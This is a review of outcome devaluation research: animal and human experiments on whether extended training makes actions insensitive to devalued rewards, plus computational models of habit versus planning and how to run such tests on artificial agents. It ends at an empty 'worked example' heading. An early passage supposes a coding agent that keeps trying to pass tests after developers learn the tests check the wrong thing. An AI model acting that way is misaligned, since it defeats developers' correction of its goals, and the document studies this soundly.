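# Does extended training make artificial agents insensitive to outcome devaluation?

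## What the outcome devaluation test measures

Outcome devaluation is a procedure from experimental psychology that tests why an animal performs a learned action. An experimenter trains the action with a reward, makes the reward less attractive while the animal has no chance to practise the action, and then counts how often the animal still performs it. The animal should slow down or stop if it was acting to get the reward, but carry on if it was merely responding to a familiar situation. The psychologists Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson developed the standard version with rats that pressed a lever for food. Other laboratories have since adapted it for mice and people, and a few researchers now apply it to artificial agents, which are programs that observe a situation, act on it and learn from the results.

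In some of the animal experiments, briefly trained rats pressed less for food that had lost its value, while heavily trained rats kept pressing. Whether longer training has the same effect on a neural network also matters in practice, because developers train agents to produce results that serve a purpose, and that purpose can lapse. Suppose a company trains a coding agent to make a set of tests pass and later finds that the tests check the wrong thing. The company would want the agent to stop trying to pass those tests once told about the problem. If extra training made agents less responsive to such information, a reassuring check on an early checkpoint (a saved copy of the agent's weights, the numbers that training adjusts) would be weak evidence about the finished model.

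### Training, devaluation and extinction

In the training phase, a hungry rat learns that pressing a lever brings food. In *Model-based decision making and model-free learning*, Drummond and Niv (2024) give four daily sessions as an example of short training and fifteen as an example of extensive training. Many experimenters train two actions with two different foods to provide a comparison. A rat that is full, drowsy or unwell will press both levers less, but a loss of value specific to one food should reduce pressing only on the lever that earned it.

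The devaluation phase happens away from the lever. The experimenter may let the rat eat its fill of one food in another cage, or may inject lithium chloride after a meal so that the rat associates the food with nausea. The change can be more direct with human volunteers. In *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) studied people who had learned to avoid an electric shock by pressing a pedal, and devalued the shock by disconnecting the electrodes from one wrist. Other researchers simply tell participants that a reward is now worthless. Dezfouli, Lingawi and Balleine (2014), in *Habits as action sequences*, call this kind of change "offline" because the outcome appears without the action. This separation is essential because if the rat pressed the lever and then ate food that made it ill, the illness would punish the pressing itself, and even a very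 simple learner would press less. If the food is devalued while the lever is out of reach, a later drop in pressing must come from combining two things learned on separate occasions, that the lever produces this food and that this food is now bad.

The experimenter then returns the lever, but pressing it no longer delivers food. Psychologists call this an extinction test, after the gradual decline of a response that no longer earns a reward. The experimenter withholds the food for the same reason the lever was removed earlier. If the rat received the devalued food during the test, it could learn then that pressing has poor results, and the experimenter would be measuring that new learning. The review *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* gives the same justification.

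During extinction, pressing falls over the session even when the food is still attractive. Experimenters therefore keep the test short, often ten minutes, and compare valued with devalued responding within it. The result can also depend on which minutes they compare. Dezfouli and colleagues gave 20 rats roughly 450 rewards each, devalued the reward for half of them, and ran a ten-minute test. The two groups pressed at about the same rate in the first five minutes, but the rats with the devalued reward pressed significantly less in the last five, so a five-minute test would have shown only insensitivity.

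*Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* (Manusky, Green and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent example of the test. Mice learned to press a lever for a chocolate or vanilla drink until they all reached the same standard of pressing. One group then trained for two more days, and the other for seven, on a schedule that made a reward available at unpredictable intervals averaging 30 seconds. Before one test, each mouse drank freely of the flavour it had worked for, and before another, it drank freely of the other flavour. The mice were full both times, so fullness alone could not explain a difference between the two test days.

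A test like this can still fail if the outcome never loses its value. The preprint *Habits Need Time* raises this doubt about people who seem to have formed habits after very little training. They may have kept responding for a snack because they still wanted it. The LessWrong post *incentive learning vs dead sea salt experiment* describes a related problem with rats, which had to drink sugar water while thirsty before they acted as though it was especially satisfying in that state. Thirst alone did not change the value that guided their lever pressing. An experimenter who skipped the tasting could mistake the rats' unchanged pressing for a habit.

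### What a response to devaluation shows

According to De Wit and colleagues, a change in an outcome's value can directly alter an action only if two conditions are met. The agent must have learned that the action produces the outcome, and it must be able to evaluate the outcome by its current needs and use that evaluation to decide whether to act. An action that meets both conditions is goal-directed, whereas a habitual action is triggered by the situation regardless of the outcome's current value.

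The distinction goes back to a disagreement about what animals learn. Edward Thorndike held that reward strengthens a connection between a stimulus and a response but is not itself part of what the animal learns. Edward Tolman held that animals learn which outcomes their actions bring. Drummond and Niv explain that the devaluation test distinguishes between these two kinds of learning. The devaluation phase involves neither the lever nor pressing, so it leaves a stimulus-response connection unchanged, and an animal that relies on that connection should keep pressing. An animal that uses a link from action to outcome should press less from the start of the test.

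Continued pressing after devaluation is harder to interpret than reduced pressing. It can mean that the habit is strong or that goal-directed control is weak, and de Wit and colleagues point out that the standard tasks do not distinguish between these. An animal that never learned which lever earned which food would also score as insensitive. In *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, Schulz and Scheuber (2026) predict that a deficit in goal-directed control should produce similar insensitivity after brief and extended training, while excess habit should produce it only after extended training. A single test after extended training therefore cannot show whether the training caused the insensitivity.

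### Model-free and model-based control

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from rewards. The agent observes the state of its environment, chooses an action, and receives a new state and perhaps a reward. Its policy maps what it observes to the probabilities of its actions. Training adjusts the policy so that the agent collects more reward over time. Reinforcement learning algorithms fall into two broad classes, which many researchers match to habitual and goal-directed control.

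A model-free agent stores a summary of how well each action has paid, or just a tendency to take it. Suppose the agent keeps one number for pressing a lever, beginning at 0. Each press earns a pellet worth 1, and after each press the agent moves its number a tenth of the way towards the reward it received:

new value = old value + 0.1 × (reward − old value)

The term in brackets is the reward prediction error, the difference between the reward the agent received and the reward it expected. After 10 presses the stored value is about 0.65, and after 100 it is above 0.999. If the experimenter then makes the pellets worthless while the agent has no access to the lever, the stored values don't change, because without a press there is no prediction error for pressing. The agent trained for longer prefers the lever more strongly, but neither agent has reacted to the devaluation.

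A model-based agent stores what its actions lead to separately from what each outcome is worth, and it computes the value of pressing from both when it chooses. If pressing always yields a pellet and the pellet's worth drops from 1 to 0, the computed value of pressing also drops from 1 to 0, with no further practice. Drummond and Niv attribute the inflexibility of the model-free method to how it stores value. It caches a single total, with no record of how much of that total came from the pellet.

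Planning makes an agent flexible, but working through possible futures takes time and computation, and the number of futures grows quickly with each extra step. Looking up a stored value takes little of either. *Predictive representations* (Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues, 2024) reviews agents between these two designs, which store predictions of which states they will visit and combine them with the current reward for each state when they choose. Setting the pellet's reward to zero immediately lowers the value these agents assign to pressing, although they simulate nothing step by step. Sensitivity to devaluation is therefore good evidence that an agent uses the current value of an outcome, but weaker evidence that it plans.

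### The devaluation index and the training-length effect

The usual way to put a number on the test is the devaluation index. If V is the response rate for the valued outcome and D the rate for the devalued one, then

index = (V − D) / (V + D)

An index of 0 means devaluation made no difference, and an index of 1 means responding for the devalued outcome stopped. The rat study *Dynamic responses of striatal cholinergic interneurons control behavioral flexibility* applies this formula to presses in a ten-minute, two-lever test.

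In a hypothetical example, a rat presses 10 times a minute for the valued food and 4 times for the devalued food after short training. Its index is (10 − 4)/(10 + 4), or 0.43. After long training the rates are 20 and 18, so the index is (20 − 18)/(20 + 18), or 0.05. The rat presses more often for both foods after long training, but the loss of value makes almost no difference to its pressing rate.

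Laboratories define the index differently. Manusky and colleagues divide devalued presses by the total, which would turn the same invented rates into 0.29 and 0.47. The mouse study *Food Restriction Level and Reinforcement Schedule Differentially Influence Behavior* divides valued presses by the total, which would give 0.71 and 0.53. In both versions, 0.5 means no sensitivity. All three formulas carry the same information, but none replaces the raw rates. If the long-trained rat had pressed 20 times a minute for the valued outcome and 14 for the devalued one, devaluation would have removed six presses a minute, just as it did after short training, but the index would have fallen from 0.43 to 0.18. Whether that rat has become less sensitive depends on whether sensitivity is measured as the absolute or the proportional drop in pressing.

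If extended training causes insensitivity, the effect of devaluation must shrink as training lengthens, which is a statistical interaction between the two. Manusky and colleagues report such an interaction between training length and test day. Their briefly trained mice pressed less on the day when the drink they had worked for was the devalued one, while the longer-trained mice showed no reliable difference between the days. Finding only that long-trained animals press more, or that they keep pressing for a devalued food, would not be enough to show this interaction.

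Task performance before devaluation must also be equal at the training lengths being compared. Extended training, or overtraining, means training that continues after performance has levelled off. If performance differed, an experimenter might be comparing an agent that is still learning the task with one that has mastered it, and a change in the index could reflect skill. Pressing rates can differ even when performance is equal. On a schedule like the one in the mouse experiment, a rat that presses at random moments 10 times a minute collects about 1.7 rewards a minute, and one that presses 20 times collects about 1.8, so the invented rat could double its pressing and perform about equally well.

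### How news of a devaluation reaches an artificial agent

When a rat eats its fill before the test, its bodily state during the test reflects the devaluation. An artificial agent has no such body, and changing the experimenter's reward function may not change anything the agent can use. Information about the devaluation must therefore reach the agent in some other way, and there are three ways this can happen.

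An agent can learn of the devaluation through its observations. It might see the pellet turn grey, encounter it in a separate room where it earns no reward, or read a sentence saying that pellets no longer count. This works only if the agent's memory or input text still holds the information at the test, and if earlier training taught the agent to use that kind of information. A policy trained only with valuable pellets may not have learned what a grey one means. It would then fail to respond because it didn't understand the signal, and it could fail this way from the first checkpoint.

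Some agents have a goal input, a separate channel that specifies what they should currently pursue. An experimenter can switch it from "pellets" to "water". An agent trained with many goals has to use this input to do its task, so more training might well increase its sensitivity to the switch. If the input was always "pellets" during training, the network could do the task without learning to use it, and the same switch is a much harder test.

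The third route is to devalue the outcome through weight updates, in a separate training phase where the outcome appears without the action and earns no reward. In a simple table of stored values, this would change the entry for the pellet but not the one for the lever. In a neural network, the two share weights, so the updates can alter lever pressing as a side effect, even if the network doesn't use the link between lever and pellet. The same number of updates may also change a long-trained network and a briefly trained one by different amounts.

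Schulz and Scheuber propose a version of the test for agents built on language models. The experimenter either sets the reward to zero in a separate phase without announcing it, or tells the agent that the outcome is now worthless. These are different tests because telling the agent puts that information in its input, while an unannounced change can affect later choices only if the separate phase alters the agent's weights or leaves a record that the agent can still read.

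The experimenter can freeze an artificial agent's weights during the extinction test, which prevents relearning through weight updates. But an agent with a memory can adapt to the results it sees during an episode, so the experimenter must still withhold the outcome.

The index can mislead when a policy has become very confident. Suppose an agent's preference for pressing, measured as log-odds (the logarithm of the chance of pressing divided by the chance of not pressing), is 1 after short training and 5 after long training, and the news lowers it by 2 in both cases. The chance of pressing falls from 73% to 27% after short training and from 99% to 95% after long training. The index is 0.46 after short training and 0.02 after long training, although the internal response to the news was the same size. The behaviour has become less sensitive because the preference was already so strong that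 the same reduction barely changed the chance of pressing, not because the agent lost track of the outcome's value.

Some agents cannot show an effect of training length under any version of the test. A model-free policy with frozen weights and no information about the devaluation will respond as before at every checkpoint, so its index is always 0. Its failure on the test after full training is therefore not evidence that overtraining made it insensitive. A perfect planner that receives the new value and always acts on it will stop working for the devalued outcome at every checkpoint. Sensitivity can fall only if the agent has some to begin with and something in it can change with further practice. An agent that chooses between cached values and planning meets both conditions. A single network that learned under changing goals and then trained for a long time on one of them may also meet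 them.

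## Experiments on rats, mice and people

The claim that long training makes animals insensitive to devaluation is based on rat experiments from the early 1980s. Researchers have since reproduced the effect under some conditions and failed to find it under others. Those conditions matter for any comparison with machines because they help separate the effects of the amount of training from those of other differences between experiments.

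### The original rat experiments

The first attempts to reduce lever pressing by devaluing the food all failed. *A theory of actions and habits in free-operant behavior* (Perez and Dickinson, 2019) lists three, published between 1974 and 1980. All three used an interval schedule, on which a press earns food only after some time has passed since the last reward. In 1981, Adams and Dickinson instead used a ratio schedule, on which every press has the same chance of earning food.

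Hungry rats pressed a lever for one kind of pellet, sugar or grain, while the other kind arrived free. The experimenters then paired one kind with illness until the rats refused it. In the extinction test, rats that now refused the pellet they had worked for pressed less than rats that refused the free one. Both groups had been ill and had lost a food they liked, so the difference must have come from knowing which pellet the lever produced.

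Adams (1982) then varied the amount of training. Rats that had earned 100 pellets pressed less after devaluation, whereas rats that had earned 500 kept pressing. Later experimenters found a similar change at other amounts of training. According to *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (Bouton, 2021), about 360 rewards can be enough to produce it when the lever is available throughout each session.

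### Ratio and interval schedules

In 1983 Dickinson and colleagues tested whether the schedule explained the early failures. Pressing twice as often earns twice as much food on a ratio schedule, but hardly any more on an interval schedule once a rat presses steadily. The schedules also tend to differ in how many presses go unrewarded and how often food arrives, and either difference might affect the devaluation test. The experimenters therefore paired each ratio-trained rat with an interval-trained one, matching the chance of reward per press in one comparison and the rate of food delivery in another. In both comparisons, devaluation reduced pressing only in the ratio-trained rats. Perez and Dickinson cite several replications.

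In a 2001 experiment by Reed, volunteers pressed a space bar in a fictional investment game. They rated the press as a more effective cause of the payoff after ratio training than after interval training, even when the payoffs matched. This fits the idea that interval schedules weaken an agent's knowledge of what its action does, although Reed measured beliefs rather than responses to devaluation.

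Rats on a ratio schedule can stay sensitive to devaluation even after very long training. Smeets, Minnaard and colleagues (2022), in *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, studied 47 rats that had to make an average of three presses for each drink of alcohol. They tested the rats after 50 sessions and again after at least 100. Before each test, the rats had 45 minutes of free access to either alcohol or a weak sugar solution. At both stages, the rats pressed much less after alcohol than after the sugar solution, and the size of the drop did not change reliably between stages. Sedation could also have slowed the rats, but the drop was similar with alcohol of half the strength.

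Individual rats differed a good deal from the average, with the devaluation index falling between the two tests in some and rising in others. Because the first test came after 50 sessions, the experiment cannot rule out a decline early in training. But it does show that rats can still respond to devaluation after training for twice as long as an already long programme.

The kind of reward may also matter, but the evidence is weaker. In the 2012 study *Ethanol Seeking by Long Evans Rats Is Not Always a Goal-Directed Behavior*, rats worked for a sugar solution with or without alcohol. On an interval schedule, devaluation reduced pressing for the plain sugar solution but not for the mixture. On a ratio schedule, it reduced pressing for the mixture too. However, direct comparisons of these groups showed no statistically significant effect of reward or schedule. A significant drop in one group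 and a non-significant drop in another do not establish that the groups differ. Some of the experiments on training length have the same problem.

### One action or two

Rats that choose between two actions with different outcomes often stay sensitive to devaluation, even on an interval schedule. In a 2010 experiment by Kosaki and Dickinson, one group of rats could press two levers, one for grain pellets and the other for a sugar solution. Another group had a single lever that earned one of these foods, and received the other food free at the same rate. After the same amount of training, devaluation reduced pressing only in the rats that had learned with two levers, even when they had just one lever at a time during the test.

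Perez and Dickinson, who offer a model of why choice has this effect, use the result to rule out another explanation of the schedule effect, which is that interval schedules produce habits by rewarding an animal for waiting between presses. Both groups worked on identical interval schedules, so they had the same incentive to wait.

The result agrees with older work. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* describes a classic study in which rats were trained extensively on two actions, each earning a different food, and still worked less for whichever food the experimenters had paired with a toxin. According to the review, many studies have found no habit after extensive training.

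Training with two actions does not always keep an animal sensitive to devaluation, though. In *The Differential Effects of the Amount of Training*, Bar Or and Klavir (2021) taught thirsty mice to press a left or right lever depending on which of two tones they heard. Each lever earned a different drink, such as chocolate milk or a strawberry and banana juice. Fifteen mice trained until they had learned the task, which took about 13 days. Another eight reached the same standard after about 15 days and then trained for roughly 12 more. Their accuracy was about 73% when they reached the standard and 76% at the end, so the extra days were almost entirely overtraining.

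The experimenters then made one of the two drinks nauseating. Both groups cut their consumption of it to about a tenth of the original level, which shows that the devaluation had worked equally well on both. In the extinction test, the briefly trained mice pressed less on the lever for the devalued drink, while the extensively trained mice pressed both levers as before. The statistical interaction needed to show an effect of training length was significant. However, both groups licked less at the port for the devalued drink.

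Bar Or and Klavir let the mice earn both drinks again for five more days. The briefly trained mice increasingly favoured the lever for the drink they still liked. The extensively trained mice kept pressing both levers about equally, even though they licked less at the port with the devalued drink. Animals can therefore treat an outcome as bad when they encounter it and still work to produce it. This is good evidence that the length of training has an effect, but the extended group had only eight mice. That group also pressed less overall, which left less room for its pressing to drop.

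*Stimulus control of habits*, a 2023 rat study, reports another case of insensitivity with two responses. The rats chose the correct lever for each signal but pressed just as much after the experimenters had made the sugar pellets nauseating. When pressing produced pellets again, these rats pressed less than control rats, so the aversion was real. In both this task and the mouse task, a signal indicated which lever to press, which may have made the task more like two separate one-lever tasks than a free choice between two foods.

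### Signals and predictable rewards

Bouton and his colleague Thrailkill initially found that habits formed more slowly when a signal was present, even though everyday habits often start with a cue, such as a phone buzzing. Their rats could earn pellets only while a 30-second tone was playing, on an interval schedule that averaged 30 seconds. Groups trained for 4, 22 or 66 sessions all pressed the lever less after devaluation. The 66-session group had earned about 1,054 pellets, roughly three times the number that can produce a habit when the lever is always available.

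When the experimenters lengthened the tone to eight minutes, extended training did make the rats insensitive to devaluation. They then realised that the rats had earned food during every long tone, whereas about half of the 30-second tones had ended without a pellet. To separate tone length from the certainty of reward, they returned to 30-second tones and compared two groups with the same number of rewarded presses. Rats that could earn a pellet during every tone became insensitive to devaluation, while rats that earned one during only half the tones stayed sensitive. The same difference appeared with six-second tones.

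Bouton proposes that animals stop paying attention to an action once its reward is fully predictable, and that an action performed without attention becomes a habit. This remains an interpretation, because the experiments did not measure attention to the action directly. But the number of rewarded presses cannot be the whole cause of habit, since matched groups with the same number gave opposite results.

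Insensitivity can develop very early with a different signal. In *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation*, Vandaele, Pribut and Janak (2017) kept the lever out of the box between trials. Each trial began when the lever slid in, and five presses earned either a grain pellet or a 20% sugar solution. After preliminary training and one session of this task, the rats pressed less for a food they had just eaten their fill of. After six sessions, which is short training by the standards of this field, the reduction was no longer statistically significant.

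But that experiment had only 13 rats, and the researchers tested each stage separately, which does not show that the effect of devaluation shrank between stages. In a follow-up, they tested ten rats after 5, 17 and 43 sessions. The five rats working for sugar solution were insensitive to devaluation at every test, and the five working for pellets were sensitive at every test. Training length made no reliable difference in either group. Rats that pressed for sugar solution with the lever always present also remained sensitive, which suggests that repeatedly inserting the lever contributed to the habit.

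The pellet-trained rats would count as goal-directed on one test and habitual on two others. They pressed less after eating their fill of pellets, but not after the experimenters had paired pellets with illness. They also did not press less after contingency degradation, in which food also arrives without pressing, so pressing matters less for getting it. Thrailkill and Bouton later repeated the lever-insertion task and found that rats were sensitive to devaluation after moderate training and insensitive after more, which is closer to the original pattern. In their version, an uncertain reward did not prevent the habit, although it had with a tone.

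### Sensitivity after a middle amount of training

Most accounts of habit assume that an animal starts out goal-directed. Iguchi, Lin and colleagues (2017), in *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, checked this by testing rats after 2, 8, 16 and 31 daily sessions on an interval schedule. Only the rats tested after 16 sessions pressed less when they were full of the food they had worked for. Sensitivity to devaluation therefore rose between 8 and 16 sessions and fell between 16 and 31, so a study that tested at only two of these points could have concluded either that training increases sensitivity or that it reduces it.

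The rats were insensitive to devaluation after both 2 and 31 sessions, but they behaved differently. After 2 sessions, they pressed a lever that had never earned food about as often as the one that had. After 31 sessions, they pressed almost exclusively on the trained lever, in rapid bursts. The early insensitivity therefore looks more like incomplete learning than habit. The groups tested after 2, 8 and 16 sessions pressed about equally often for the devalued food, and sensitivity emerged because rats with more training pressed more for food they still wanted.

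The evidence is stronger for the rise in sensitivity than for the later fall. The effect of devaluation differed significantly across the groups with 2, 8 and 16 sessions. To examine longer training, Iguchi and colleagues continued training the ten rats that had already had a devaluation test after 16 sessions, then tested them again and analysed that test separately. The rats' pressing rate was still rising, so the longer programme was not overtraining in the strict sense. The researchers also suggest that their strain of rat may learn slowly, since other laboratories have found sensitivity after very few sessions.

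Whether long training appears to matter can also depend on the measure. In *Exploring the relationship between actions, habits, and automaticity*, Garr and Delamater trained rats on a sequence of actions for 20 or 60 days. After devaluation, both groups performed the sequence less, by a similar amount. But devaluation had different effects on how long the two groups took to start and complete the sequence, which a count of completed sequences would not have shown.

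### Surprise and changes of place

Bouton reviews several experiments from his own laboratory in which animals regained sensitivity to devaluation after long training, without any new learning about the action. This suggests that the training had not destroyed their knowledge of what the action produces. In one experiment, rats pressed a lever for either grain or sugar pellets until their pressing no longer depended on the pellet's value. Half of them then had a single session in which the lever unexpectedly produced the other kind of pellet. When the experimenters devalued the original pellet, these rats pressed less, but the others did not.

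Surprises that didn't involve the lever also restored sensitivity to devaluation. One was a 30-minute meal of an unrelated pellet in the home cage just before the test. Another was free pellets in a different box on days between the last training sessions. Satiety tests usually begin with an unusual meal too, so they might weaken the habit they are meant to detect.

A change of place had a similar effect. Steinfeld and Bouton trained rats briefly in one box and then extensively in another that looked, smelled and felt different. They made the pellets nauseating in both boxes. The rats kept pressing in the box where they had trained extensively but pressed less in the box where they had trained briefly. In another experiment, rats also became sensitive to devaluation again in a third box where they had never pressed a lever. A new place tends to reduce habitual pressing in general, but in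 the same place, rats with devalued pellets pressed less than control rats whose pellets were still good.

Extended training seems to have stopped the rats in these experiments from using their knowledge of the outcome, but not to have erased that knowledge. Bouton points out that this contradicts the assumption in Perez and Dickinson's theory that habit learning removes such knowledge. The result also means that insensitivity to devaluation in the training environment does not predict insensitivity elsewhere. A researcher who tests a habit in a new setting could find normal sensitivity and wrongly conclude that extended training had no effect.

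### Experiments on people

For almost a decade, the main evidence that overtraining produces habits in people came from one experiment, which Tricomi, Balleine and O'Doherty reported in 2009. Their participants lay in a brain scanner and pressed keys for two snacks, guided by abstract images on a screen. Sixteen people trained for one day and fifteen for three days. Each person then ate one of the snacks until it no longer appealed. In the test, the one-day group pressed less for that snack, while the three-day group kept pressing for it.

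De Wit and colleagues tried to produce the same effect in five experiments between 2011 and 2016, but longer training did not reduce sensitivity to devaluation in any of them. A total of 16 participants would have given an 80% chance of finding an effect as large as the one Tricomi and colleagues had reported, and De Wit and colleagues aimed for at least 24 in each group. In their electric shock task, 36 people practised with each signal twice and 38 practised with each signal 33 times. A second experiment replaced the shock with a loud noise. In a third, the experimenters told participants that some outcomes had lost their value and counted how often participants still responded for those outcomes. The last two experiments repeated the snack task.

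The shock experiment was a fairly weak test of overtraining, since even the longer programme had only 99 trials, all on one day. The repeats of the snack task are harder to dismiss. Bouton suggests that the participants may have formed habits that some feature of the procedure then switched off, as surprise does in rats. This is possible, but nobody has identified the feature, and until someone does, almost any negative result could be explained the same way.

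In 2022, Pool and colleagues published a larger test carried out in several laboratories. In their main analysis, which they had specified in advance, one day and three days of training led to similar reductions in responding for the devalued snack. Gera and colleagues obtained almost the same result in 2023 with participants in a scanner, as in the original experiment. When both teams sorted participants by their responses, they found that most people in both training groups had barely adjusted to the devaluation. They proposed that the task does produce habits, but so quickly that one day of training is enough.

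Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, argue that many of these people still wanted the snack they were working for. Participants knew that they would not have to eat what they earned during the test and could save it for later. Some may not have eaten enough beforehand to lose their appetite for it. A fall in the group's average rating of the snack does not show that it lost its appeal for every participant, and Gera and colleagues had themselves found more habit-like responding among participants for whom its appeal fell less. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues also doubt that a habit could reach full strength in one day. If it did not, three days of training should produce a stronger habit than one.

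To test their explanation, they replaced the snacks with money. After training, one of the two outcomes began to cost participants money while the other still paid. Of the 107 people in the analysis, 55 had trained for one day and 52 for three. Training length again made no difference, but this time most participants' responses looked goal-directed. Habit-like responses were more common among people who had misunderstood the devaluation instructions. In a new analysis of the data from Pool and Gera and their colleagues, habit-like responding also depended on how well the devaluation had worked.

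The money experiment makes the idea of an instant habit less plausible, but it is ambiguous because losing money gives people a strong reason to control themselves. A strong devaluation might suppress a habit that a weak one leaves visible. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* describes lemonade experiments that fit this possibility. People learned to associate symbols with a lemonade, and seeing a symbol made them work harder for it. The experimenters then made the lemonade taste bad. When participants had to drink the lemonade as soon as they earned it, the symbol stopped having this effect. When they could take it away in bottles, the effect disappeared at first and then returned. These experiments did not vary training length, but they show that responses to a cue depend on how much the devaluation matters to the person at that moment.

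A null result in the snack or money tasks could therefore mean that longer training didn't strengthen the habit, or that people overrode a stronger habit. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues favour the second explanation for human habits in general, and think that tasks with unlimited time to respond measure habits poorly.

### Practised responses under time pressure

If people override habits, the habits should be easier to see when people have too little time to override them. Hardwick and colleagues tested this in 2019. Participants learned which response went with each image, and some practised for several days. The experimenters then changed some of the correct responses and controlled how long participants had to prepare each one. *Computational insights from a novel habit induction protocol* (Oh and Collins, 2025) summarises the result: the extensively trained people made more errors that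 matched the old response, mainly when they had less than 600 milliseconds. With more time, the same people could respond correctly.

Luque and colleagues reported in 2020 that, over several days of training, people became slower to give the correct response to signals for devalued outcomes. The delay suggests that they first had to suppress a practised response, although a count of correct responses alone would have suggested full control.

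Oh and Collins looked for the effect within a single session. Participants learned to steer a figure through a small maze using six keys, and practiced for either 200 or 600 trials. They then learned a second version in which two of the correct keys were swapped, and afterward alternated between the two versions. The researchers measured how much more often people used the old key in the new version than the new key in the old version, correcting for random errors. This difference was larger in the 600-trial group for responses made between half a second and one second. By two and a half seconds, the groups no longer differed reliably.

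The details of the result weaken it as evidence that practice makes people inflexible. The longer-trained group did not make reliably more old-key errors in the new version. The difference came largely from their making fewer errors in the version they had practised, possibly because they knew it better. The researchers also excluded about half of the otherwise eligible participants, mostly for inattention or for strategies such as pressing keys at random.

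The experiments by Hardwick and colleagues and by Oh and Collins changed which response was correct, but did not devalue an outcome. The participants still wanted to respond correctly. The experiments show that long practice can leave a fast response that competes with a newer one, but they do not directly show that the fast response no longer depends on the value of its outcome.

### What a comparison with machines can assume

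It is reasonable to assume that extended training makes some animals insensitive to outcome devaluation in some experimental designs. Adams found this effect in rats, and Bar Or and Klavir found the required interaction between training length and devaluation in mice. But Bouton and Thrailkill's rats stayed sensitive after earning about 1,054 pellets, and repeated attempts to obtain the effect in people have failed. These results don't justify assuming that an artificial agent will become insensitive if it trains for long enough.

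Whether a single agent stays insensitive to devaluation is therefore weak evidence for or against the analogy. The animal results suggest varying how closely reward follows effort, how many outcomes the agent can choose between, and how predictable its rewards are, while holding the amount of training constant. The time-pressure results are harder to apply to artificial agents because they depend on a fast response that slower deliberation can correct, and a network that does the same amount of computation before every action may have no such second stage.

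## Theory of competition between habit and planning

Arbitration is the rule that decides, at each choice, whether a fast stored response (a habit) or slower planning controls behaviour. The review *Hierarchical Action Control* describes a family of computational theories in which habit and planning compete. Some of these theories predict that planning will win early in training and habit later. They are useful for thinking about artificial agents because they explain why the change happens, and so imply when it should not.

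### Using the more certain estimate

Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, proposed that the brain relies on whichever controller gives the more certain estimate of an action's value. Their simulated agent has a model-based controller, which searches through possible sequences of actions, and a model-free one. Both controllers represent each value as a probability distribution, whose variance indicates how far the estimate may be from the truth. For each action, the agent uses the mean of the distribution with the lower variance.

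Suppose planning gives a value of 0.8 for pressing a lever, with a variance of 0.01, while the stored value is 0.7 with a variance of 0.03. The agent uses the planning estimate because its variance is lower, and that estimate will fall if the food loses its value. If more training reduces the variances to 0.008 for planning and 0.006 for the stored value, the agent will switch to the stored value and stop responding to devaluation. Daw and colleagues add that an agent could instead weight the two estimates by their certainty and average them, as one of the neural agents discussed later does.

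Planning has the advantage early in training because it makes better use of limited experience. Once the agent learns that the tray contains food, planning immediately raises the value of every action that leads there. Stored values change more slowly, because the value of entering the tray must rise before it can raise the value of pressing the lever.

Daw and colleagues explain the later shift to habit by assuming that each step of a search adds some error, since a realistic search has to skip some possibilities. More training does not remove this error. Neither controller's estimates ever become completely certain, because both controllers give less weight to old experience in case the task has changed. But the stored value of a lever press eventually becomes more certain than the planned value, which requires a longer search. In simulations of up to 100 rewarded trials, averaged over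 250 runs, lever pressing became insensitive to devaluation, while entering the food tray stayed sensitive because it was one step closer to the food.

The researchers also simulated an agent with two actions that earned two different foods. Its lever pressing stayed sensitive to outcome devaluation throughout training. The agent had less experience of each action, which favoured planning because planning makes better use of limited experience.

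In this theory, the switch to habit depends on the search error, whose size Daw and colleagues chose themselves. Without that error, planning would remain more certain than habit however long the agent trained. The theory therefore gives no reason to expect a switch in an artificial agent that plans by completely searching an exact simulator of its environment.

The theory also has trouble explaining why practised choices are faster. In the theory, both controllers calculate a value at every choice, so relying on the stored value saves no time. Rats often pause at a junction in a maze and look from one path to the other, but they do this less as they learn. Pezzulo, Rigoli and Chersi (2013), in *The Mixed Instrumental Controller*, point out that brain activity resembling a mental run down each path also fades with practice. This suggests that the rats plan less often, rather than planning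 every time and ignoring the results.

### When planning is worth the time

Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray (2011), in *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, proposed a rule that lets the agent skip planning altogether. The habit system stores a normal distribution for the value of each action. Before choosing, the agent uses these distributions to estimate how much it would gain by learning an action's exact value. It plans only if the expected gain is larger than the reward it would miss while deliberating.

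The formula for the gain comes from Dearden, Friedman and Russell (1998), in *Bayesian Q-learning*, who developed it to decide when an agent should explore unfamiliar actions. Learning an action's true value is useful only if it changes the agent's choice. Let m₁ be the highest mean among the available actions, m₂ the second highest, and x the true value of the action under consideration. Then

Gain(x) = m₂ − x, if this action has the highest mean and x < m₂

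Gain(x) = x − m₁, if another action has the highest mean and x > m₁

Gain(x) = 0, otherwise

For example, suppose the agent expects action A to be worth 1.0 and action B to be worth 0.2. If it learned that A was worth 0.1, it would switch to B and gain 0.1. If it learned that A was worth 0.6, it would still choose A, so it would gain nothing from the information.

The agent doesn't know x before it plans, so it averages the gain over all the values that the habit system considers possible. Writing p(x) for the habit system's distribution, the value of perfect information is

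VPI = ∫ Gain(x) p(x) dx

The cost of planning is the average reward per unit of time, R, multiplied by the time that deliberation takes, T. The agent plans if

VPI > R × T

Keramati and colleagues derive this rule from the aim of maximising discounted future reward. Let Q be the stored value of an action and g the discount factor, by which a reward's value is multiplied for each unit of time the agent waits. Planning raises the expected value to Q + VPI but delays the reward by T, so planning is worthwhile if g^T × (Q + VPI) exceeds Q. When g is close to 1, Q is roughly R/(1 − g) and a delay of T reduces it by a fraction of about T × (1 − g), which is a loss of about R × T.

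The agent applies the rule to each action separately, so it may plan for one action and use the stored mean for another. It then chooses an action at random, with higher-valued actions more likely to be chosen. Checking the rule takes little time because the habit system already stores the mean and variance that the rule uses.

The expected gain from planning depends only on the habit system's estimates. Devaluing the food away from the lever changes the planner's information but not those estimates, so it does not affect whether the agent plans. A well-trained agent can therefore have stored the food's new value and still press the lever, because it no longer uses the planner. This fits Bouton's evidence that overtrained rats retain knowledge of the outcome without using it.

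### A worked example

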